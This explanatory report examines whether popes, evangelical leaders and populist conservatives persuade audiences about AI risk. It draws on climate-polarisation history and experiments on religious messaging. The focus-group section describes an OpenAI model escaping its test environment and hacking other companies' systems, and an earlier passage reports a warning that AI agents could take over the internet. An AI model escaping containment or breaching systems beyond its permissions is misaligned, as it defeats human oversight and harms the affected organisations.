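# Religious leaders and conservative figures as in-group messengers on AI risk

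## Why it matters who warns about AI

Religious leaders and conservative figures are among the most prominent critics of how companies are building artificial intelligence. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV, a Chicago native, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter of high teaching authority from a pope to the Church and often to everyone. American evangelicals, Protestants who believe that salvation comes only through personal acceptance of Jesus Christ, have their own writers and pastors who warn about AI. Some populist conservatives, who see ordinary workers, families and the nation as in conflict with corporate and technological elites, warn about it too. Many people who listen to these critics distrust scientists, progressives and technology companies.

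An in-group messenger is a speaker whom an audience counts as one of its own because of a shared faith, party or way of life. The hope is that people are less likely to dismiss a warning as the other side's cause when it comes from their own side. For example, a Republican who would ignore a Democratic senator talking about the dangers of AI might listen to a pastor who makes the same point.

Laws usually need votes from more than one political camp. Resources for the Future argued in *Partisan Views* (2024) that although large majorities of Americans favor various policies to limit global warming, those policies will not pass unless many Democrats, independents and Republicans agree on them. Democrats and Republicans once gave pollsters nearly the same answer on whether warming had begun, but their answers later diverged. Opinion on AI could also divide by party.

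### How climate change became a party issue

Partisan sorting is the process by which opinion on an issue comes to line up with party membership. In 1997 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans when the effects of global warming would begin, and 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they already had, so party membership did not predict the answer. By March 2008, as the sociologist Riley Dunlap reported in *Climate-Change Views*, the figures were 41% and 76%. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, they were 28% and 82%. Answers to two other questions that Gallup has asked over the years also diverged by party.

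| Gallup question | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 42% | 73% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |
| News reports exaggerate the problem | 1997 | 34% | 23% | 11 |
| | 2008 | 59% | 18% | 41 |
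| | 2026 | 71% | 3% | 68 |

Republicans becoming less convinced explains only part of the partisan gap on climate change, though people often tell it as the whole story. Between 1997 and 2026, Democrats moved 36 points toward believing that warming has begun and Republicans moved 19 points the other way, so Democrats account for about two thirds of the gap on that question. Republicans moved more than Democrats on whether the news exaggerates warming.

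Dunlap's explanation is that voters followed elite cues, which are public signals from leaders that tell followers where their group stands on an issue. A cue from a party or its leading politicians is called a party cue. After Republicans took the House of Representatives in 1994, the parties in Congress drew apart on environmental votes, while their voters still differed only modestly. In 1997 governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut carbon emissions, and conservative commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh began attacking both the evidence for warming and the proposals to limit it. Their favorite target was Al Gore, the Democratic vice president. Republican leaders grew skeptical, and in Dunlap's account ordinary Republicans followed.

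The order of events is consistent with leaders having caused the change, but a sequence of polls cannot prove that they did, and Dunlap says only that it is likely. Krosnick et al. (2000) provide better evidence on timing. They ran one national survey in September and October 1997, just before that autumn's public debate about warming, and another between December 1997 and February 1998, after the debate had ended. Between the two surveys, strong partisans began to follow their own side.

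Dunlap ended his 2008 article by asking whether Republican voters would come to share John McCain's view on global warming. McCain was an in-group messenger: he was about to become the Republican nominee for president, and he had proposed laws in the Senate to reduce carbon emissions. The share of Republicans who think warming has begun has since fallen by 13 points. Nobody can say what the share would be without McCain, but one prominent Republican was not enough to change the party's view.

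President Trump and Pope Leo have given similarly conflicting cues about AI. In mid-September 2026 Trump called fears about the technology a hoax, as Aaron reported in *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (2026) for the evangelical broadcaster CBN. Two weeks later a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that he said he was not in "panic mode", but that the experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and were not "fake news". The next day Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House, and they agreed to police themselves, according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* (2026). A Republican Catholic who followed the news that month was under cross-pressure, which means belonging to groups that disagree.

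### Worry, policy and trust

"Concern about AI" can mean worry about a risk, support for a policy, or trust in the person giving the warning. These attitudes can divide along party lines at different speeds, and one can divide while the others don't change.

In climate polls from 1997 to 2008, for example, Republicans became somewhat more worried about warming but much less trusting of the people reporting it. The share of Republicans who saw warming as a serious threat in their own lifetimes rose to 29%, while among Democrats it rose from 36% to 50%. Republicans also became more likely to accept that most scientists believe in warming (from 39% to 56%), but the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose by 25 points. The increase in worry did not last. *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017) found that 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans worried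 a great deal. By 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

People may also support policies that their group's usual politics would oppose. About 44% of evangelicals favor stricter environmental regulation, according to Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025), although only 24% are Democrats or lean Democratic. At least about 20 of those 44 percentage points must therefore come from Republicans and independents. The reverse is just as possible on AI, where someone may fear the technology and still not want any federal agency involved.

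A speaker can lose an audience's trust in a dispute about something else. In August 2025, 84% of Catholic Republicans viewed Pope Leo favorably and 6% unfavorably. By June 2026, those figures were 72% and 22%, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), while the views of Catholic Democrats had barely changed. Between those dates, Leo and Trump had clashed in public over the war in Iran and other matters. Most Catholic Republicans still like the pope, so this is at most an early stage of partisan sorting. But how much they trust him when he talks about AI depends partly on what he says about war.

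A messenger might therefore change one of these attitudes but not the others. A sermon could make a congregation more worried about AI without increasing support for any bill, and a survey that measures only worry would not show whether support had changed.

### Who the speakers are and whom they reach

Evangelicals make up 23% of US adults and Catholics 19%, according to a survey of more than 36,000 people in 2023 and 2024 (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, *Religious identity*, 2025). In the same survey, 70% of evangelicals were Republicans or leaned Republican, while Catholics were split between 49% Republican and 44% Democratic, including leaners (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, *Religion, partisanship and ideology*, 2025). Each party had the support of 46% of all adults, again including leaners, and these figures can be used to estimate what share of each party the two groups make up.

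| | Share of US adults | Lean Republican | Lean Democratic | Share of Republicans | Share of Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestants | 23% | 70% | 24% | about 35% | about 12% |
| Catholics | 19% | 49% | 44% | about 20% | about 18% |

The evangelical estimates agree with Baptist News Global's breakdown of the same survey, in which 74% of Republicans are Christian and nearly half of those Christians are evangelical. Among Democrats, 50% are Christian and about a quarter of those are evangelical. The research institute PRRI (2026), which surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025, reports lower numbers because it lists white evangelicals separately from Black and Hispanic Protestants. It found that white evangelicals are 28% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats, and that white Catholics are 17% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats.

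Party preference varies a good deal by race among both Catholics and evangelicals. White Catholics favor the Republicans (60%), while Hispanic Catholics favor the Democrats (54%). Among evangelicals, 80% of white people and 58% of Hispanic people lean Republican. Religion and party have also become more closely linked. PRRI found that the share of white evangelicals who call themselves Republicans rose from 43% in 2013 to 66% in 2025, and the share of white Catholics who do so rose from 29% to 45%.

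An evangelical leader who warns about AI addresses the core of the Republican Party, while Pope Leo addresses a large minority of both parties. Republican-leaning Catholics, whom Leo and Trump pull in opposite directions, are about 9% of American adults.

Unlike the other two groups, the Vatican has a central teaching authority. When a pope publishes an encyclical, bishops, schools and parishes all over the world can teach from the same text. That gives Catholics a clear statement of where their Church stands, but it does not oblige them to agree. The best-studied precedent, Pope Francis's 2015 climate encyclical *Laudato Si'*, is a reason to check how audiences responded to such a text before assuming that they followed it.

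No one can speak for evangelicals in this way. The Southern Baptist Convention, their largest denomination, accounts for 4% of US adults, or about one evangelical in six. Another 7% of adults identify as nondenominational Protestants or Christians, the only major Protestant family whose share of the population has grown since 2007. Some scholars define evangelicals by doctrine and others by politics, and the sociologist Robert Wuthnow has argued that many Americans knew the word only from polls and applied it to themselves mainly at election time. If he is right, some of them may treat a signal from the Republican Party as a signal from their own religious group. Sermons also have limited reach, since only half of evangelicals go to church every week and nearly a quarter seldom or never go. Evangelical warnings about AI therefore reach people through magazines, broadcasters, books and denominational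 resolutions, and a listener may encounter several that conflict.

The populist right has no membership and no doctrine that anyone could vote on. Its voices on AI are media figures, such as the broadcaster and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and elected officials, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. They share a party with the tech right, a group of Republican-aligned investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and few rules. Because the president has sided with fast development, Republicans often get conflicting cues from the head of their party and from populists who criticize the AI companies. These critics can claim to speak for the party's voters, but not for the party itself.

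### Which dangers they mean

"AI risk" covers several different fears. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. Many who fear this are thinking of superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but some expect trouble sooner. Winfield reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. Other critics fear that AI will take people's work, chatbots will harm children, a handful of companies or governments will gain too much power, or armies will let machines decide whom to kill.

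Speakers who sound alike often have different items from this list in mind, and one speaker may move between them. In August 2026 Leo told a meeting of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family, as Gioino reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026). A month later he defended the experts who fear that AI will go rogue. The evangelical writer Russell Moore raised the same fear in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), asking why nobody seemed to care that the heads of the leading AI companies regard their systems as almost beyond human control. A father who hears a broadcaster talk about chatbots and teenagers may want age limits on apps but have no opinion about superintelligence.

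## How a religious or partisan source changes minds, and by how much

Suppose a pollster asks that father to rate, from 0 to 100, his support for a law that would make AI companies test their systems for safety. He has probably never settled on a number. A standard model in survey research assumes that he thinks of a few things that bear on the question, gives most weight to whatever is most on his mind, and reports the average. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, use this model to explain how a religious message could change a political opinion. In symbols, his answer is

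$$A = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where each $v$ is the level of support that one consideration favors and each $w$ is the weight he gives it. Three considerations might come to his mind:

| Consideration | Support it favors ($v$) | Weight ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies make a mess of things | 10 | 3 |
| AI could take his son's job | 80 | 2 |
| China will not slow down | 20 | 1 |

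His answer is (30 + 160 + 20) / 6 = 35, so he leans against the law.

A message can add a consideration or change the weight of an existing one. If his pastor preaches that people should not hand moral decisions to machines, and he gives that thought a value of 90 and a weight of 1, his answer rises to 300 / 7, or about 43. A sermon on the dignity of work may contain nothing new to him and still raise the weight he gives his son's job from 2 to 3, which brings his answer to about 41.

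The case for in-group messengers is mostly that people give an argument more weight when it comes from someone in their own group. Suppose the father hears the argument about moral decisions from a professor he distrusts and gives it a weight of only one half. His answer is then about 39. The argument moves his answer by 4 points when the professor makes it and by nearly 8 when the pastor does.

Sarkar and Coppock collect several reasons scholars have given for why religious messages might get this extra weight. Clergy have moral authority, and their claims are hard to disprove and may come with a promise of reward or punishment after death. A sermon also lets everyone in the congregation know what the others have heard, and a familiar theme can remind them of years of similar teaching. When the speaker belongs to the listener's own group, the listener may conclude that most of the group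 agrees.

The formula also shows when a message will have little effect. A new consideration moves the answer by $w(v - A)/(W + w)$, where $W$ is the total weight of what the person already had in mind. Someone with the same starting answer as the father but twice as much in mind would move 4 points instead of 8, and someone who already agreed with the pastor would hardly move. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) make the related argument that, in foreign policy, the effect of an elite cue depends on how opinion on the issue was distributed beforehand. AI is newer to most people than global warming, so their views on it should be easier to move. On some AI policies, though, few people are left to persuade. In an Institute for Family Studies survey, about 80% of Americans wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harms to children (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial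 Intelligence*).

### Identity or inference

A leader can also endorse a policy without giving any argument. Researchers have two main explanations of why that would change anyone's mind.

In the identity model, people move toward the positions of groups they belong to or like, and away from those of groups they dislike. If the Southern Baptist Convention endorsed the safety-testing law, Southern Baptists would become more favorable to it, people who dislike Southern Baptists would become less favorable, and people with no feelings about them would not change their views.

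In the inference model, people treat the endorsement as information about the policy. Most voters know nothing about a bill on AI testing. If they hear that Southern Baptists support it, they might infer that it isn't left-wing, whatever they think of Southern Baptists. A conservative who isn't Southern Baptist would then like the bill more, and a progressive might like it less. If voters can infer only that decent people think the bill is good, the opinions of Southern Baptists and outsiders should shift by about the same amount.

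A larger effect among insiders would therefore support the identity model, while the inference model is compatible with several patterns. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalyzed a set of experiments and found that a party's support for a policy made its own voters more favorable to it and the other party's voters less favorable. The inference model could also explain this result, because a Democrat may infer that a bill Republicans like will do things Democrats oppose.

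If people respond to religious leaders the way they respond to political parties, each endorsement of concern about AI wins some people and loses others, so a broad coalition needs many different endorsers. If they mainly treat an endorsement as evidence that the concern is sound, one respected leader could help persuade nearly everyone.

### What 43 experiments found

Sarkar and Coppock collected the original data from 43 randomized studies, reported in 26 papers. The studies gave them 58 pairs, each made up of a religious treatment and a political attitude it was meant to change. The topics included immigration, climate change, redistribution, violence and marriage equality. They converted every outcome to a common scale that can be read as running from 0 to 100, and reanalyzed every study in the same way. This let them include results that the original papers had left out, which made up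 31% of their estimates.

The research estimated three effects. The first is the effect of a religious message compared with no message or an unrelated one. The second is its effect compared with a secular message of similar content, such as an appeal to charity that cites the Bible against one that cites common humanity. The third is the effect of a religious leader's endorsement of a policy.

| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect in points (standard error) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
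|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message | 36 | 1.2 (0.8) | 3.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Religious message against secular message | 14 | 0.9 (1.0) | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Religious endorsement | 8 | 1.0 (1.3) | about 3 | 2 | 0 |

All three averages are about 1 point, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the example above, the father's pastor added nearly 4 points to what a secular speaker could achieve, but in the 14 real comparisons the religious version added about 1 point.

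The effects varied widely around these averages. Estimates of a message's effect compared with no message ranged from −14 to +31 points, although both extremes are imprecise. One of the more reliable large effects came from Nigeria, where researchers played people a recording of a well-known Muslim cleric asking them to accept repentant members of the armed group Boko Haram back into their communities. Support for doing so rose by 10 points. Sarkar and Coppock do not know why some messages work so much better than others.

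Endorsements have an average effect of 1.0 points with a standard error of 1.3, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.3, or −1.5 to 3.5 points. That interval is for the average endorsement. Predicting the effect of publicizing a particular bishop's support for a particular AI bill also requires allowing for the spread between cases, which has a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard deviation is √(1.3² + 3²), or about 3.3, so the 95% interval for a new case is −5.4 to 7.4 points. Because there are only eight estimates, a standard small-sample correction widens this to roughly −7 to 9. On these figures, a new endorsement has about a 62% chance of helping at all and an 11% chance of helping by more than 5 points.

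### Do believers respond more?

Sarkar and Coppock also checked whether people who shared the speaker's religion moved more than those who didn't, and whether devout members moved more than the less devout. Of 66 such comparisons within individual studies, 3 were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. On average, insiders moved 1.4 points more than outsiders in response to a message and 0.9 points more in response to an endorsement, but neither gap is distinguishable from zero.

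The estimate of the endorsement gap comes from five studies and has a standard error of 2.5, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −4 to 6 points. An advantage of 5 points among insiders, which would be valuable to a campaign, is still possible. The evidence on devotion is firmer for messages. Across 25 comparisons, the devout moved 0.8 points more, with a standard error of 0.7, so a large difference is unlikely. For endorsements, the devout moved 2.7 points less, though that could be chance.

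One of the eight endorsement studies comes close to what AI campaigners have in mind. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers told a group of white evangelicals that the US government recommended masks. They told another group the same thing, adding that the evangelical leader Franklin Graham agreed. Sarkar and Coppock estimate that Graham's support raised the importance people gave to masks by 3.2 points. The increase was 2.0 points among regular churchgoers and 5.3 among the rest, but the difference is too uncertain to conclude that more committed believers respond less.

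The experiments provide little evidence that believers respond especially strongly to their own leaders, or that outsiders react against those leaders. The lack of backlash is more encouraging for Pope Leo than for a party politician. If a papal endorsement moved every American Catholic by 1 point and nobody else, the national average would rise by about 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If it moved non-Catholics equally, the rise could be five times as large, provided they heard about it.

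The main advantage of in-group messengers may be that they reach people others can't, even if they are no more persuasive per listener. An evangelical who would change the channel when a computer scientist appears may sit through a sermon on AI risk. Experiments that show the message to everyone in the treatment group cannot measure this advantage.

### Party cues are larger

Party cues move opinion more than this. For *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked American adults in January 2021 about five policies, including foreign aid, single-payer healthcare and an audit of the Federal Reserve. For each policy, they randomly chose whether to show a respondent the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who disagreed on all five. Respondents who saw them moved toward their own side's leader by about half a point on a seven-point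 scale, equivalent to about 8 points on a 0–100 scale. Three days later, about half of the effect remained, with a 95% interval from 10% to 84%.

Comparing eight points with one is unfair, though, because Tappin and Hewitt picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects, and their respondents saw a liked leader and a disliked one at the same time. They also describe an experiment by Coppock in which a weaker party cue moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations but had no detectable effect ten days later. The average religious endorsement in Sarkar and Coppock's collection moved opinion by 0.036 standard deviations. Party cues therefore look roughly four to eight times as strong as religious endorsements, but the religious average is so uncertain that the ratio could easily be quite different.

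Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, tested 34 policy issues and found that the effect of party cues varied widely between them. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, a two-wave panel study, found that party cues moved people less on issues they considered important, especially when the cue went against their party's usual position. A Republican who knows what a testing law would require and already cares about AI should therefore be harder for a party leader to move.

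An endorsement from the opposing party can also reduce support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) told people which parties supported or opposed an imaginary trade agreement, and support fell when a respondent's own party opposed it or the other party backed it. A bill on AI could lose Republican support just because prominent Democrats championed it.

Republican critics of AI also have less influence than the president. In a randomized experiment by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First, Trump's endorsement of a bill swayed his supporters more than endorsements by Republican lawmakers did, on some measures more than twice as much, according to a summary in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. Trump may already be influencing views of AI. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about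 AI over the past year, and suggested that the president's enthusiasm may be reassuring some in his party. Such polls cannot separate his influence from other differences between the parties.

### Sermons, popes and legislators

Years of preaching could change minds more than one paragraph in a survey does, but how much more depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose each weekly sermon adds 1 point. If the effect halves every three days, as with Tappin and Hewitt's party cues, the total levels off at little more than 1 point. But Tappin and Hewitt also cite an experiment in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their effect after a month. At that rate, the total would level off at about 6 points. Both figures are generous because they assume that the fiftieth sermon adds as much as the first, even though the listener has many other considerations in mind by then.

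The collected experiments give some support to this reply. Sarkar and Coppock found that messages resembling real religious communication had effects 3.4 points larger than those of short, artificial ones. However, they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results and are not very confident in it. They mention one trial that gave people six months of evangelical teaching, but it measured different things, so they could not compare it with the rest.

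Few of the experiments used anyone as prominent as a pope. Prominence might help, since people who have followed a leader for years may give that leader's view more weight. But it might not help if people already know the view or dislike the leader for other reasons. The closest precedents are the experiments on Pope Francis and climate change. Sarkar and Coppock reviewed one of these without having its data, and its result was consistent with their averages.

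Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. An experiment outside the main collection found that a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points, far more than any endorsement moved a political opinion. Religious leaders ask people to give to charity all the time, so it's hard to know whether they could also get people to call a senator about AI.

Finally, a religious leader might influence policy without changing public opinion. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* cites a 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even when most voters already agree, a pope can draw attention to the issue or make it politically safer for a nervous legislator to support regulation. A survey experiment would not detect these effects. However, the article also notes that Congress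 had not yet passed such regulation.

### Tests of messengers on AI

No published trial appears to have randomly varied whether a warning about AI came from a religious or conservative speaker. Several studies come near.

Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by Pope Leo, Senator Hawley and three prominent supporters of AI development. Sixty percent agreed with Leo that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilization has ever created. But the researchers hid the speakers' names, so they couldn't measure the effect of the speaker. They could have measured it by showing the names to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

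The same survey included a randomized experiment in which each respondent considered a candidate from one party with one position on AI. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. This result is useful to a politician choosing a position, but it doesn't show whether Hawley persuades other Republicans to adopt that position by taking it himself. The institute also has a stake in the debate because it has campaigned against preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on AI.

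Only one of these studies randomized the speaker, and it used a scientist and a journalist. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short positive or negative text about AI and the environment from one of the two speakers. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 30 points when it came from the journalist and 28 when it came from the scientist. The speaker made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, people's interest in a refrigerator with AI. The content of the text mattered far more than the speaker, at least for two speakers whom few people regard as leaders of their own group. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points on the same scale, so people's beliefs changed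 much more than their policy views.

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious suggest that conservatives care who is speaking. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes July 2026 sessions in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they heard arguments about AI. One argument was that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

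Engagious never tried a conservative messenger, so its results can't show whether conservatives need one. Its script worked better in the second round, after the firm added a concrete event, but it also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the improvement may have several causes. In the first round, participants supported the firm's six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also focused on content when they tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern rises when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long.

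*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a trial that began in August 2026, in which 600 to 800 people were to reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither before giving their opinions on AI policy. The trial could show whether thinking about one's group changes one's view of AI, but it can't measure a speaker's influence because it doesn't include a speaker.

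Cost may be one reason why nobody has tested whether a warning about AI is more persuasive from a pastor than from someone else. In Sarkar and Coppock's endorsement studies, 1 point was about 0.036 standard deviations, so opinions had a standard deviation of around 28 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. They would need about 1,200 per group to detect an effect the size of Franklin Graham's, and fewer than 200 for one as large as that of Tappin and Hewitt's party cues. Testing whether evangelicals respond more than other people would take several times as many.

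## What Pope Francis's climate encyclical did to American opinion

Researchers have compared the effect of a pope's warning about climate change with that of a similar warning from someone else. On June 18, 2015, Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment. Several American research teams surveyed people before and after it came out to find out whether a pope could persuade conservatives to worry about climate change, which many of them saw as a left-wing cause.

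Francis wrote that there was "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming, and that Christians had a duty to protect God's creation. He called for policies to cut carbon emissions drastically within a few years, and for changes to the economies and lifestyles of industrial countries (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, 2020). He also approvingly cited scholars who blame climate change mainly on deregulated capitalism. An American conservative could therefore accept his claims about warming and still reject the encyclical.

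Advocates of climate action hoped that conservatives, especially conservative Catholics, would listen to the head of a socially conservative church, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate opinion at Yale, expected Francis to find "receptive ears among Catholic Republicans" (CleanTechnica, *Many US Catholic Politicians Out Of Touch On Climate Change*, 2015). But Catholics were already divided by party in a Pew survey taken shortly before the encyclical's release, in which 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans said human activity was changing the climate (cited in Li, Hilgard and colleagues, *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, 2016).

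### Opinion in the following months

YouGov's *Pope's encyclical on climate change may have changed some minds* (2015), published six days after the encyclical, reported that some Catholics and even some Republicans had come to accept that people were changing the climate. A shift of about the same size had followed a US government report on global temperatures that January, but it had soon disappeared.

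Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities followed people for longer, surveying the same adults in spring 2015 and again in early October, just after Francis had visited the United States. They published the results as *The Francis Effect* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015). The panel had 905 members, according to Commonweal. Between the two surveys, the share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31% to 44%, Religion News Service reported in *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015).

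About a third of the Catholics and a sixth of all the Americans in the panel said Francis had influenced their views on global warming. Half of those people said they had become more concerned and 8% said they had become less concerned, according to National Catholic Reporter. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and opinion could have shifted between spring and October for other reasons.

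Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to separate the pope's influence from those other reasons by comparing groups within the same panel. They reasoned that the letter, if it had an effect, would move Catholics who attended church weekly more than everyone else, because they were more likely to hear about it and take it seriously. Panel members had rated, from 1 to 5, whether Congress, President Obama, companies and ordinary citizens should do less or more about global warming. Each number in the table is a group's change minus the change among non-Catholics who did not attend church weekly, as implied by the researchers' regression and converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

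| | Attend weekly | Attend less often |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| Non-Catholics | −1.9 | 0 |

Among Catholics, weekly churchgoers moved 4.9 points further toward action than the rest, while among non-Catholics they moved 1.9 points less. The 6.8-point gap between those differences is statistically significant, and Schonfeld and Winter-Levy attribute it to the encyclical. But churchgoing Catholics gained only about 2 points on non-Catholics who went to church less often. Most of the gap arises because less observant Catholics and churchgoing non-Catholics lagged behind that same group, and it's hard to see why the encyclical would have caused that.

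Two of Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's other results fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Churchgoing Catholics became more likely to call warming a religious issue (p = 0.067). Among the 181 people who had doubted in the spring that warming was happening, churchgoing Catholics' doubt fell more than other people's (p = 0.079). If a fifth of those doubters were Catholic and a third of these went to church weekly, that result depends on about 12 people. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy say their method probably understates the pope's influence, since the people in their comparison groups had also heard about the encyclical.

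Churchgoing Catholics who grew more certain that warming was real tended to want more done about it. Coming to see warming as a religious issue was less closely linked to wanting action. These are only correlations between changes in the same people. If the changes in belief caused the changes in support, a pope does more for a policy by convincing Catholics that a danger exists than by convincing them that it concerns their faith.

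Some of the effect was on people who were already convinced about climate change. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, used a panel from the same months and found that the message led these people to take certain kinds of political action.

### The evidence for backlash

In popular accounts, the encyclical did harm. Climate Home News, for example, wrote that it had "backfired" with Republicans. The main evidence for a backlash, meaning a shift in opinion away from what a message recommends, comes from Li and colleagues.

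Interviewers telephoned 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 in the two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both samples. They asked how serious climate change was, whether humans were causing it and whether most scientists believed in it, and combined the answers into an index of concern. Of those interviewed after the release, 29% said they had heard of the encyclical.

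On average, people who had heard of the letter were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. The same pattern appeared in opinions on whether climate change would hurt the poor most, and it did not differ between Catholics and non-Catholics. This widening of the political divide was small, with a standardized coefficient of −0.11, compared with −0.32 for political leaning itself.

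Li and colleagues also had people rate, from 1 to 5, how credible Francis was on moral obligations to address climate change. Conservative Catholics who knew of the letter rated him lower than those who didn't, and the pattern was reversed among liberal Catholics. The researchers concluded that conservative Catholics had dealt with their cross-pressure by source derogation, rejecting a message by lowering one's opinion of the person who gave it. The political split over his credibility seems to have been milder among Catholics than among other Americans, so a shared faith may have protected him somewhat.

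These comparisons cannot show that the letter changed anybody's mind. People who follow politics closely tend to hold stronger partisan views, and they were also more likely to hear about the encyclical. Suppose the letter has no effect on a group of 100 conservatives. Forty of them follow the news closely and rate their concern about the climate at 20 out of 100, while the other sixty rate theirs at 40. If 20 of the news followers and 10 of the others hear about the letter, those 30 have an average concern of about 27, and the remaining 70 have an average of about 34. A survey would find that the conservatives who had heard about the letter were less concerned by more than 7 points, which would look like backlash.

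Li and colleagues raise this objection. They adjusted their results for people's use of conservative and liberal media, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. Their informed group also included the 16% of people interviewed before June 18 who had heard that an encyclical was coming. The published text cannot have changed their answers.

Following the same people over time is a better test, and the team interviewed 602 of its respondents twice. Of these, 175 had not heard of the encyclical at the first interview but had by the second. Their views on climate change did not become significantly more polarized. Conservatives still tended to rate the pope as less credible, though conservative Catholics may have been less willing to do so than other conservatives.

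The panel was too small to rule out backlash. The smallest average shift that could be reliably detected by comparing those 175 people with the 270 who never heard of the letter is about a fifth of a standard deviation, more than five times the average effect of a religious endorsement in the experiments described earlier. A difference between liberals and conservatives would have to be even larger to be detected.

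*Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* (Landrum, Lull and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the same 602 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. It found that knowing about the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would harm the poor most. The effect was indirect, through the pope's credibility. Liberals who knew of the encyclical came to find Francis more credible on climate change, and conservatives were less likely to. People who found him credible were more likely to accept what he said. Landrum summarized the study in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement by saying the pope had "excited his base". Catholics rated his credibility highly whether or not they had heard of the encyclical.

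In this account, the letter changes people's view of the pope, which then changes their view of climate change. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who already worries about warming has a reason to think well of a pope who agrees. Interviewing people twice helps establish what they thought beforehand, but it can't settle which opinion changed the other.

### Experiments with the pope's name and face

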